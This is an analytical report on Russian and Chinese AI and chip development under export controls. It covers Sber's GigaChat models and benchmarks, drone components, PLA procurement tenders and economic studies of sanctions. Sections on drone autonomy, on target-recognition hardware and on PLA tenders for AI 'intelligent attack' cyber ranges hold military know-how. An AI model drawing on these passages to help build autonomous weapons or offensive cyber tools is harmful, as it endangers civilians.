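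*The Kremlin*, from the Indian think tank Gateway House, describes the state as the main financier of Russian AI. Skolkovo, a government technology hub, offers start-ups tax exemptions and grants of up to $5 million, and state companies invest directly. But grants of that size cannot pay for a large language model. Experts put the cost of developing Sberbank's newest one at 4 to 6 billion roubles ($50–70 million), according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). The finance ministry owns half of Sberbank, so the state can back such a project through the bank without a separate budget line.

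Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026) reports that Sber expects to earn about 500 billion roubles from AI in 2026. Most of this is probably savings and extra profit within the bank, since an industry forecast put all AI sales to Russian companies and government bodies at 170 billion roubles in 2025.

The state also wants control over AI. In July 2026 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the country's first comprehensive AI law. The law requires AI systems to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Models that pass a government security check can get "trusted AI" status, which gives them an advantage in state procurement. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control,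 and that Moscow now hopes to export this arrangement.

### Which models are Russian?

Sber trains its largest models from scratch but takes much of their design from DeepSeek. It describes *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)* as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained on Sber's own collection of text. The model uses a mixture of experts and latent attention, which DeepSeek invented to save memory.

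GigaChat 3.5 Ultra departed further from that design. Sber's engineers replaced some of the latent-attention layers with linear attention, whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. They also added a step to keep training stable. Sber says the model needs about a quarter as much memory per token as its predecessor and generates text about 20% faster. Linear attention came from foreign research, so this change is re-innovation.

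GigaChat 4, which Sber released on 26 November 2026, has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them per token. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that it has the same mixture-of-experts design as DeepSeek V3. The model also uses DeepSeek's method for reading only the most relevant parts of a long text. Sber has published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially.

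Sber aimed to train GigaChat 4 on about 20 trillion tokens, which gives a rough figure for the compute:

6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one and a half times the computation DeepSeek used to train V3 two years earlier, and a thirteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If Sber's 9,000 chips were all H100s running at 30% of their theoretical speed, they could do that much computation in about three weeks. Kontur's claim that Russia is only applying existing technology, not trying to create new services, is therefore too strong.

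Yandex has relied more directly on foreign work. It trained a small model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, from scratch, but started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro in 2025 from the published parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. T-Bank, a private Russian bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen3. Starting from an existing model saves most of the cost of pretraining. Maxim Bolotskikh, an industry expert quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), said that more and more Russian companies were adapting open models because doing so was cheaper and faster and often worked better for practical tasks.

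The Ifeng commentary reports that a later version, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro, matched leading commercial models on more than 60% of tasks specific to Russian. That result comes from Yandex's internal tests and is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other languages or on difficult programming tasks.

### Is Russia six months behind?

In September 2025 Russian industry leaders said that they were about six months behind global competitors. A year later German Gref, the head of Sberbank, gave the same figure for the gap with Chinese models. Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones in mid-2026, so his estimate implies that Russia trails the United States by ten to twelve months.

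Sber's published scores for GigaChat 4 allow a check. The American scores are also the developers' own.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (80.9%) | 12 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (77.3%) | 9 months |
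| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 23.9% | Grok 4, July 2025 (25.4%) | 16 months |

A lag of nine to sixteen months behind the United States means a lag of roughly three to twelve months behind China, so Gref's estimate of six months is plausible. Test scores for Sber's previous model also support it. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 in Sber's tests in July 2026, while DeepSeek V3.2, which was seven months older, averaged 61.0. The industry's 2025 claim of a six-month lag behind the whole world looks too optimistic.

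Even Gref's figure may be too favorable to Russia, since the tests are public and Sber ran them itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on the US government's private tests than on public ones, and GigaChat 4 might too. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Sber's model card gives GigaChat 3.5 Ultra 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but Antipov reports 64.7% from Sber's later comparison. The second figure may be for the reasoning version that Sber released in September.

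GigaChat 4's weakest result was on Humanity's Last Exam, where DeepSeek 4.1 scored 43.4%. GigaChat 4 did better on command-line tasks, beating DeepSeek 4.1 and almost equalling Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Programming skill depends heavily on post-training, which needs less compute than pretraining, so a company with few chips can improve a model's programming faster than its general knowledge.

Gref blames the lag on compute. He said that whoever can run many experiments in parallel wins, and he feared that the lag would persist, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). This fits the arithmetic above, since Sber has enough compute for one large training run but not for the hundreds of trials that would show how to improve the next one. He also claimed that Chinese companies have no shortage of computing capacity, according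 to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). That is true only in comparison with Russia, since MiniMax and Moonshot both describe compute as a serious constraint.

Some officials now play down the AI race. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, told the same conference that how people use a model matters more than its size. In November Vladimir Putin said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова* (2026) presents this as a revision of his earlier view that a country with a monopoly on AI would rule the world.

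### The turn to China

At the end of 2024 Putin ordered the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. In May 2026 Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese processors. Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely choice.

Huawei has few AI chips to spare. It reportedly aims to make 750,000 of the 950PR, the version for running models, and to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which implies a price of at most $16,000 each. At that price, Russia's entire 2025 spending on accelerators would buy about 47,000 chips, or 6% of the target. Huawei could therefore meet Russia's needs, but only by making ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wait. The 950PRs would help with training only indirectly, by freeing Sber's Nvidia chips from answering users.

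Fear of sanctions is less of an obstacle for Huawei than for other suppliers. Dobrynin found that Chinese and Indian companies were wary of selling to Russia in case the United States punished them too, but Huawei has been on the American blacklist since 2019.

The Chinese and Russian chip industries are also growing closer. The Russian company Tramplin Electronics sells a processor, Irtysh, based on a design from China's Loongson. Element, Mikron's parent company, has reportedly begun producing chips in China for Chinese carmakers. Sber bought 41.9% of Element in January 2026. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington research group C4ADS, expects each side to gain more access to the other's industry, "probably skewed in China's favour".

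Russia's official definition of technological sovereignty requires national control, home-grown lines of development and the means to manufacture. Its AI industry meets these conditions only in the upper layers of the technology stack, closer to applications than to hardware.

| Layer | What Russia uses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Older foreign machines | Mostly bought before 2022 |
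| AI chips | Mainly Nvidia | Grey imports |
| Software for running GigaChat | SGLang and vLLM | American university projects, free to download |
| Model design | Mixture of experts, latent attention | Largely published by DeepSeek |
| Training and parameters | GigaChat | Sber |

GigaChat 4 can fairly be called sovereign, since no foreign government can withdraw parameters that Sber trained and holds. The hardware is a different matter, because Sber's suggested setup for running the model is two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each. Buying from Huawei instead would still leave Russia dependent on a foreign supplier. Gateway House nevertheless describes the whole stack as sovereign, "from chips to foundation models", citing ALTAI, a Russian chip that imitates the brain's neurons.

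The change would still help Russia, because a willing supplier offers warranties, software support and regular deliveries, which smugglers don't. But China could stop selling whenever it needed the chips itself or wanted a concession. When Moscow withheld its sample bomb in 1959, China could fall back on half-built plants and its own engineers, whereas Russia has no half-built AI chip industry to fall back on.

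In October Gref promised that in 2027 Sber would show how to develop "the whole technology stack", according to Prime's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026). Mikron is still far from producing 28 nm chips, so that stack will almost certainly contain foreign ones.

### Why Russia has fared worse than China

Russia lost most of its suppliers within weeks in 2022, while the United States tightened its controls on China over several years. Chinese companies could therefore stockpile machines and memory, buy weakened Nvidia chips legally and rent better ones abroad.

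The bigger difference is what each country had when the restrictions began. China had SMIC, dozens of immersion DUV machines and a growing group of toolmakers, while Russia had Mikron. Russia could not catch up quickly, however urgent the need, because it had no experience of volume production at an advanced node.

Russia's market is also too small to pay for an advanced chip factory. About 200 million people speak Russian, compared with China's population of 1.4 billion, and Russia does not make phones or computers for the world. Sanctions did give local companies a captive market when Western services left. Yandex's browser, which includes its Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to the Ifeng commentary. That is enough to support a chatbot business, but a chip factory needs far more customers.

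Russia also lost many engineers. Its digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, went abroad in 2022. One developer of Kandinsky, Sber's image generator, joked that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field were in one rented flat in Yerevan. China loses talent too, but it can pay former ASML engineers to come home. Emigration has probably hurt Russian AI less than the chip shortage has, since Sber still had enough people to train GigaChat 4.

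The war makes Russia's other problems worse. The armed forces compete with civilian companies for smuggled electronics. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 carried an Nvidia minicomputer. Maggard thinks the defence industry can still afford Western chips while civilian companies cannot.

Ukrainian drones have targeted Russian data centres since October 2026. They struck Sber and Yandex sites that held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services soon returned, but full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected customers' data. The next month Putin proposed partnerships with private companies to build data centres quickly, but the industry is short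 of electricity and chips.

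## Does military AI need the most advanced chips and models?

Most military AI seen in use so far does not need the most advanced chips or models. A drone can recognise a vehicle using a computer that draws no more power than an incandescent light bulb, and a headquarters can run a capable language model on a server or two. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, but armed forces can often download one that a company has already trained. Frontier AI seems to matter most in cyber operations. It may also help with large-scale analysis and weapons research, but there is less evidence for this.

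### Chips and power for each use

| Use | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and guidance on board a drone or missile | One small module | 7–60 watts |
| Analysis and planning in a headquarters | 6–16 data-centre chips | 3–20 kilowatts |
| Running a model for 50,000 people at once | 800 data-centre chips | 1 megawatt |
| Training a large model | 2,000–50,000 data-centre chips | 2.5–60 megawatts |

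These rough figures are for commercial hardware and leave out cooling. The third row assumes that an eight-chip server can answer 500 people at once.

Jamming can cut a drone off from a remote server, so its software has to run on board, where weight and battery life limit the hardware. Nvidia's Orin modules, which Ukrainian specialists have found in some Russian drones, draw between 7 and 60 watts. They can run image-recognition networks such as YOLOv5, which anyone can download. The largest version of YOLOv5 has about 141 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek V3.

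A lead in data-centre chips gives little advantage in small drones. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, more than a small drone can supply. But on-board AI needs fairly modern chips. Samsung makes Nvidia's Orin, a processor used for on-board AI, on an 8 nm process, which is within reach of China's SMIC but far beyond Mikron's 90 nm line in Russia.

Running a model in a headquarters mainly requires enough memory to hold it. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a military language model that the Chinese company DataExa launched in 2023. Its largest version, with at least 130 billion parameters, apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible, because 130 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 260 gigabytes and six chips provide 384.

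Training a large model takes far more power than running AI on a drone. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have drawn about 2.6 megawatts, roughly 100,000 times as much as a 25-watt drone module.

### Russia's drone programme

Russia has concentrated on the AI uses that need the least computing power, as T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) observes. Bondar's 2026 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found that Russian military developers build applications on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, France's Mistral, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Sber trains its own large models, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the defence ministry.

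The Russian military rates its own AI on a nine-point scale of technology readiness, where 1 means basic research and 9 means proven in use. It rates image and sound analysis at 6 to 9, but text analysis at only 1 to 3. Better text tools would be useful because commanders and their staff spend more than 55% of their planning time on documents. CSIS blames the gap on immature software for Russian military texts, a lack of certified tools, and state institutes accustomed to building missiles and bad at software. A shortage of chips does not explain the gap, since a headquarters needs only a few.

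Four drones show how uneven the results have been.

| Drone | Developer | AI functions | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Kronshtadt, a company dependent on state orders | Operator assistance, with promises of swarms | No confirmed use of swarms |
| Lancet | ZALA Aero, which sells to civilian and military customers | Target recognition and help in the final approach | An operator probably still steers |
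| Molniya | Volunteer engineers, later with state funding | Following a target that an operator has chosen | Mass use |
| V2U | Not publicly known | Finding and choosing targets itself | Probably autonomous in later versions |

Kronshtadt had the most ambitious plans but achieved the least. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down its Orion drone, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. By contrast, volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam and plywood, and the government paid for mass production only after the design had worked at the front.

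The V2U drone is the best evidence that Russia has used a fully autonomous weapon. Early versions had mobile-phone modems, but those that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of receiving an operator's commands. Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. That case is weaker evidence of autonomy because V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The missing modems show that the later drones flew without human control, but not how reliably they distinguished military targets from civilian ones.

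### Where the parts come from

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign components from captured Russian weapons. Bondar picked out 705 drone parts in the database that could support AI.

| Type of part | Number | American companies' share | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland 23%, Netherlands 8% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | None above 14% |
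| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China 16%, Japan 15% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts. This understates Russia's dependence on China, because the count goes by where a company is headquartered, and much of the Western hardware reaches Russia through Chinese and Hong Kong traders. The count also leaves out parts unrelated to AI, such as the V2U's Chinese motors and batteries. It includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so most of the 465 are probably much simpler than an Orin module.

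Russia mainly contributes the airframes, the assembly and the software that adapts foreign models. The government also wants domestic engines, electronics and flight controllers, and a draft strategy calls for Russian companies to meet at least 75% of the country's demand for drones by 2030. Processors will be the hardest part to replace, though a drone assembled in Russia around an American processor could still count towards that target.

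Most Russian weapons rely on even more ordinary electronics. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) describes the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone whose generator uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems. The US commerce secretary testified that Ukrainians had found chips from dishwashers and refrigerators in Russian equipment. Russia's imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 and then returned to pre-war levels, with 98% of the components arriving through third countries.

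Controls on AI chips cannot stop Russia from importing simple chips for its weapons, because those chips are in household appliances all over the world. Russia's arms industry depends on imports even for these chips and has kept going because the imports are hard to block, so its success in obtaining them is not an example of indigenous innovation.

### What the Chinese military asks for

China has not fought a major war since it began adopting AI, so outsiders know its military AI mainly from documents. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024.

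Many of the requests were for software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because the Chinese military worries about the quality of its officers. One unit wanted to forecast political events from news and social media, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

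Chinese military units started asking for DeepSeek's models by name in 2025. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites requests for help with translation, image comparison and flight-path analysis, and for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Because the models are open-weight, a unit can run them on a closed network. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that one project required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work without an internet connection.

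Estimates of how often DeepSeek appears in procurement documents vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of such documents in six months, while Taiwan News cites a Reuters count of about a dozen tenders in 2025. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the military's procurement site publishes every day.

Some of this work runs on Chinese chips. 100 Trust, a private company that has won one of the largest DeepSeek contracts, builds its servers mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend AI chips. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters also found that military-linked organisations were seeking Huawei chips and that some were using them, but it could not verify all the tenders.

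China's military also wants American chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a study of more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025. Military units and academies named specific chips or computing equipment 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with two open-weight models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, three H100s could hold both models in memory, so the laboratory probably wanted to adapt them or run them at high speed.

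University records provide firmer evidence, because they include completed purchases. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. It had also rented eight-chip H200 servers for seven months at about 441,000 yuan per server, roughly the price of buying one chip. But the two purchased chips went to the university's management school, so even a confirmed sale to a military-linked university does not prove military use.

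Some Chinese military researchers have also used the outputs of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train domestic systems for defence work. Baptista (2026) reports this in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, citing a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents.

### What a tender can prove

A tender proves that a unit wanted something, could describe it and expected to pay for it, but not that anyone supplied it, that it worked, or that soldiers use it.

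| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A unit wanted the item | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | A supplier won the order | Whether the item arrived and worked |
| Paper or patent | Researchers worked on the idea | Whether any unit adopted it |
| Weapon recovered in battle | The armed forces used it | How well its AI performed |

Another CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, compared with the more than 9,000 requests from the same years. CSET compiled the awards as a separate dataset, so the two counts cannot be used to calculate the share of requests that succeeded. Some awards may also never have become public.

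Public tenders are also an unrepresentative sample. The military publishes them partly to attract companies that do not usually work with it, and keeps its most sensitive projects secret. The tenders therefore probably overstate the role of commercial products such as DeepSeek and reveal little about AI in China's main weapons. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated Chinese military purchasing and did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

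Research papers can be even less reliable. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military experts who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. R1 is V3 with further training, so the two are the same size. Even at one byte per parameter, either model would need more than ten times the memory of the largest Orin module. A drone could carry only a much smaller model, such as one distilled from R1. The experts' other complaint, that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, is more useful because it concerns behaviour they could test.

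### The case for good-enough technology

Those who argue for good-enough technology say that military advantage depends on what reaches the troops, in what numbers, and how quickly it improves, rather than on having a slightly better model in a laboratory. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* makes this argument about the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone, and attributes its success to continuous changes after it entered combat.

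Russia's cheap Molniya drone supports the argument on cost. It originally cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $11 million, against about $20 million for the Lancets. These figures count launches rather than hits, so they do not show which drone did more damage per dollar.

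Simple software on ordinary devices has also helped. Russian drone crews and artillery units share targets through Glaz/Groza, a system that runs on laptops and tablets. CSIS found that it cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. In early 2025 Russian military scholars thought their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Russia partly made up for this by copying what worked and teaching it widely. One volunteer organisation set up training centres in about 20 cities.

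This is strong evidence about drones and artillery in a long land war, but weaker evidence about how much a frontier lead matters, because Russia and Ukraine both fight largely with cheap drones and commercial electronics. Many Chinese requests are for quite different tasks, such as finding American ships and submarines or countering American satellites. The war in Ukraine has hardly tested whether good-enough AI can do these tasks.

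### Where frontier compute matters

Cyber operations are the clearest case for frontier AI. In the British and American tests, the leading American models could exploit about half of the software flaws, and Kimi K3 none of them. A lead of a few months matters more here than for drones, because an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it until someone fixes it. In March 2025 a Chinese military unit in Anhui issued a tender for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". But tests and tenders are not evidence of what either country can do against a defended network.

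Large-scale analysis needs a lot of compute, but not necessarily the newest chips. A military that wants to search every satellite image and intercepted message can use many older chips if it has the electricity. China's shortage of AI chips is unlikely to prevent this, since the military could take priority over civilian customers, as the bomb programme did. Huawei is thought to have made 800,000 chips in 2025, and 1% of them would fill 500 orders the size of the laboratory's request for sixteen H100s.

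The evidence also suggests that weapons research uses older hardware. In July 2024, one Chinese military unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100s, which date from 2017, or A100s. In April 2026, a university institute bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. Both are evidence of demand for restricted American chips, but not for the most advanced ones. More compute would let engineers try more designs, but these records do not show how much better the weapons would be.

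The tenders show that the Chinese military wants American chips, although Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it "simply can't rely" on them and did not need them. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a US congressional commission also concluded in November that the military wanted them, adding that Chinese AI chips still trailed Nvidia's. But the military does not necessarily need them, since most of the known requests are small enough for Chinese chips to meet.

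A better argument for restrictions, from McFaul and Bresnick, is that the Chinese military depends indirectly on frontier compute. It uses models that companies such as DeepSeek trained on American-designed chips, so anything that slows those companies should also slow the military. This is convincing for tasks that today's models do badly, including cyberattacks. It is less convincing for translation or drafting documents, because the military already has models for those jobs and export controls can't take them away. The argument hardly applies to Russia's drones, whose developers can use any suitable model published by a company anywhere in the world.

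## Do technology restrictions slow domestic innovation or speed it up?

Technology restrictions usually slow innovation at companies that lose foreign machines and partners, and speed it up at the domestic suppliers that pick up the lost sales. In Chinese chipmaking, the slowdown is clearest in the most advanced processes and the speedup among makers of less advanced tools. It is uncertain which effect is larger overall, because that depends on what China would have built without the controls.

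### What China would have built anyway

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what a country built and what it would have built without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Sales of Chinese chips and chipmaking tools have risen quickly since 2022. They would probably have risen anyway, because Beijing was already paying companies to replace foreign products and the AI boom was increasing demand for chips worldwide.

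CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets that China published in September 2015. Chinese toolmakers were to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes by 2025. China also planned to produce immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Aishengna's DUV machines and the EUV prototype in Shenzhen are both roughly on the 2015 schedule or slightly behind it, even though they look like responses to the controls.

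The starting date is also disputed. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the decisive moment for China's leaders came before October 2022, in April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. If so, comparing the years before and after October 2022 misses much of China's reaction.

An increase in a company's research spending after restrictions does not by itself show that the restrictions caused it. Huawei's research spending rose by 23% between 2019, when the United States blacklisted it, and 2022, but it had already risen by 70% between 2015 and 2018. CSIS found a similar pattern among the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, whose research spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

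Market shares are also hard to interpret. CSIS estimated that Chinese toolmakers held 9.6% of their home market in 2023, while Bernstein estimated 15%. CSIS later put the 2024 share at 25%, so either the share jumped in a single year or the estimates count different things.

The controls initially denied China less chipmaking equipment than their wording suggests. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study of monthly trade up to August 2024, found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21% but had no clear effect on American equipment exports, while other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%. Chinese factories were probably stockpiling before the rules tightened again. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were struggling to absorb the equipment they had already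 bought.

### How denial hurts and how it helps

Losing foreign suppliers means losing expertise as well as machines. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese factories plan advanced production lines, install equipment and fix problems, and they sometimes did contract research for them. Chinese toolmakers could buy American components and hire American experts. The export controls introduced that month made much of this illegal.

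Knowledge may also arrive more slowly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. This is weak evidence of lost knowledge, since Chinese engineers can read the same inventions in American patents. American companies may have filed fewer applications mainly because they no longer expected to sell products in those fields in China.

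On the other hand, a ban gives domestic makers a guaranteed market. China had subsidised its toolmakers since 2014, but they sold little through 2021 because Chinese factories preferred foreign machines. Losing access to those machines pushed the factories to buy domestic ones, which subsidies had largely failed to do. Huawei, for example, is now at the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, according to American Affairs.

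Foreign tariffs, by contrast, shrink the market by taking customers away. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese companies more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. Whether pressure from abroad stimulates invention therefore depends partly on whether it enlarges or shrinks the market for the inventor's product.

Restrictions can also push research towards whatever is missing. Jin and colleagues looked for this effect in AI, where Chinese developers have worked hard on models that need less compute. In the weeks around four American policy announcements, the number of times developers copied an open language-model project to work on it rose by 0.14 a week per project in China, compared with 0.01 in the United States. But the study inferred each developer's country from the time of day, a crude method. It also found that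 Chinese papers on efficient AI increased relative to American ones after the 2022 controls. The study counted papers rather than their share of all AI research, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could explain part of that increase.

### A chip factory chooses a tool

A simplified example shows how a ban creates customers. Suppose a Chinese factory needs an etching machine that will process 100,000 silicon wafers over its life. Each wafer that survives earns the factory $200 after other costs.

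| Machine | Price | Wafers that survive | Factory's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | $5 million | 98,000 | $14.6 million |
| Chinese, first version | $3 million | 80,000 | $13.0 million |
| Chinese, improved version | $3 million | 90,000 | $15.0 million |

Before the ban, the factory buys the foreign machine because it earns $1.6 million more with it than with the Chinese one. Other factories do the same, so the Chinese toolmaker sells nothing and never learns why its machine ruins so many wafers. The government could subsidize the factory to buy the Chinese machine, but it would have to pay at least $1.6 million per machine.

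After the ban, the factory's only alternative to the Chinese machine is no machine, so it buys the Chinese one and earns $1.6 million less than before. The toolmaker gets $3 million and the chance to study what went wrong with 20,000 wafers. If the toolmaker can raise the number of wafers that survive to 88,000, its machine becomes as profitable for the factory as the foreign one. At 90,000, the factory would keep buying Chinese machines even if the United States lifted the ban.

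The threat of a ban can be enough to make the factory choose the Chinese machine. If the foreign supplier had to stop servicing its machine halfway through the machine's life, the machine would become useless and would earn only $4.8 million. If the factory thinks the chance of this is above about 16%, the Chinese machine is the better choice. The memory maker YMTC seems to have reasoned this way. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the company, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full-time on removing American technology from its supply chain.

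This mechanism requires a usable domestic machine. The Chinese machine in the example pays for itself only if 15,000 wafers survive, and a ban that also cuts off its foreign components could make it too unreliable to sell. If no domestic machine exists, which is largely Russia's position in advanced chips, a ban stops production.

### What happened to Chinese companies

Economists have tried to estimate how much companies would have innovated without the restrictions by comparing companies that lost access to technology with similar companies that did not. Two of the most detailed studies reach opposite conclusions about the companies directly affected.

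In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a 2007 American rule on goods that the Chinese military might use. A draft of the rule covered 77 types of product, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. They compared companies that had imported any of the remaining 59 with companies that had imported only the 18 removed. The ones that had imported only the removed products are a good comparison group because the American government had considered controlling those products too.

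Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, instead studied the Entity List, the American blacklist. They identified 182 Chinese companies on it and compared them with companies in the same industries that had similar patent records.

| Outcome | Liu and colleagues: product controls | Cao and colleagues: blacklisting |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | up 49% | not measured |
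| Patent applications | up 41% | down 10% |
| Patent quality | granted patents also rose | down 14% when weighted by citations |
| Domestic suppliers | patents related to controlled products up 361% | small rise in fields that supply the sanctioned ones |

The two results may differ because blacklisting cut personal ties as well as supplies. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patenting came from companies that had previously invented things with Americans. Blacklisted companies without American partners did not patent less, and by some measures patented more. The 2007 rule restricted certain products but left companies free to work with Americans on other things.

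Neither study is conclusive. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. The 361% rise in patents among suppliers started from a very low base, from roughly one patent a year per 50 companies to one per 11. The study that found this rise identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Some companies may have become suppliers because of the rule, which would exaggerate its effect on companies that were already suppliers.

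Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no clear effect of blacklisting on research spending. They matched blacklisted companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges with similar ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. In the first year after blacklisting, total assets fell by about 6% and government subsidies rose by about 23%. The subsidies may have replaced money that the companies would otherwise have lost.

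Their result casts doubt on studies that measure "research intensity", meaning research spending divided by a company's assets or sales. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, for example, reports that intensity rose by 16.6% in the year after blacklisting. If a company's assets shrink by 6% while its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises by about 6%. Shrinking assets could explain some of the reported increase, but probably not all of it.

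Over a longer period, the damage to blacklisted companies looks much greater. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers 149 companies with data up to 2024. Blacklisting reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not clearly affect solvency. The sample included only companies that reported results for at least three years after blacklisting, so it would have missed any that collapsed sooner. Lower revenue leaves less money for future research unless the government makes up the difference.

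Domestic suppliers gained in both of the detailed studies, as the factory example predicts. But Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that controls reduced innovation at listed companies in the short term by lowering the quality of imported products. Their study covered 2010 to 2017, and upstream companies were among the worst affected. A supplier may therefore gain customers but still innovate less if it depends on foreign parts itself.

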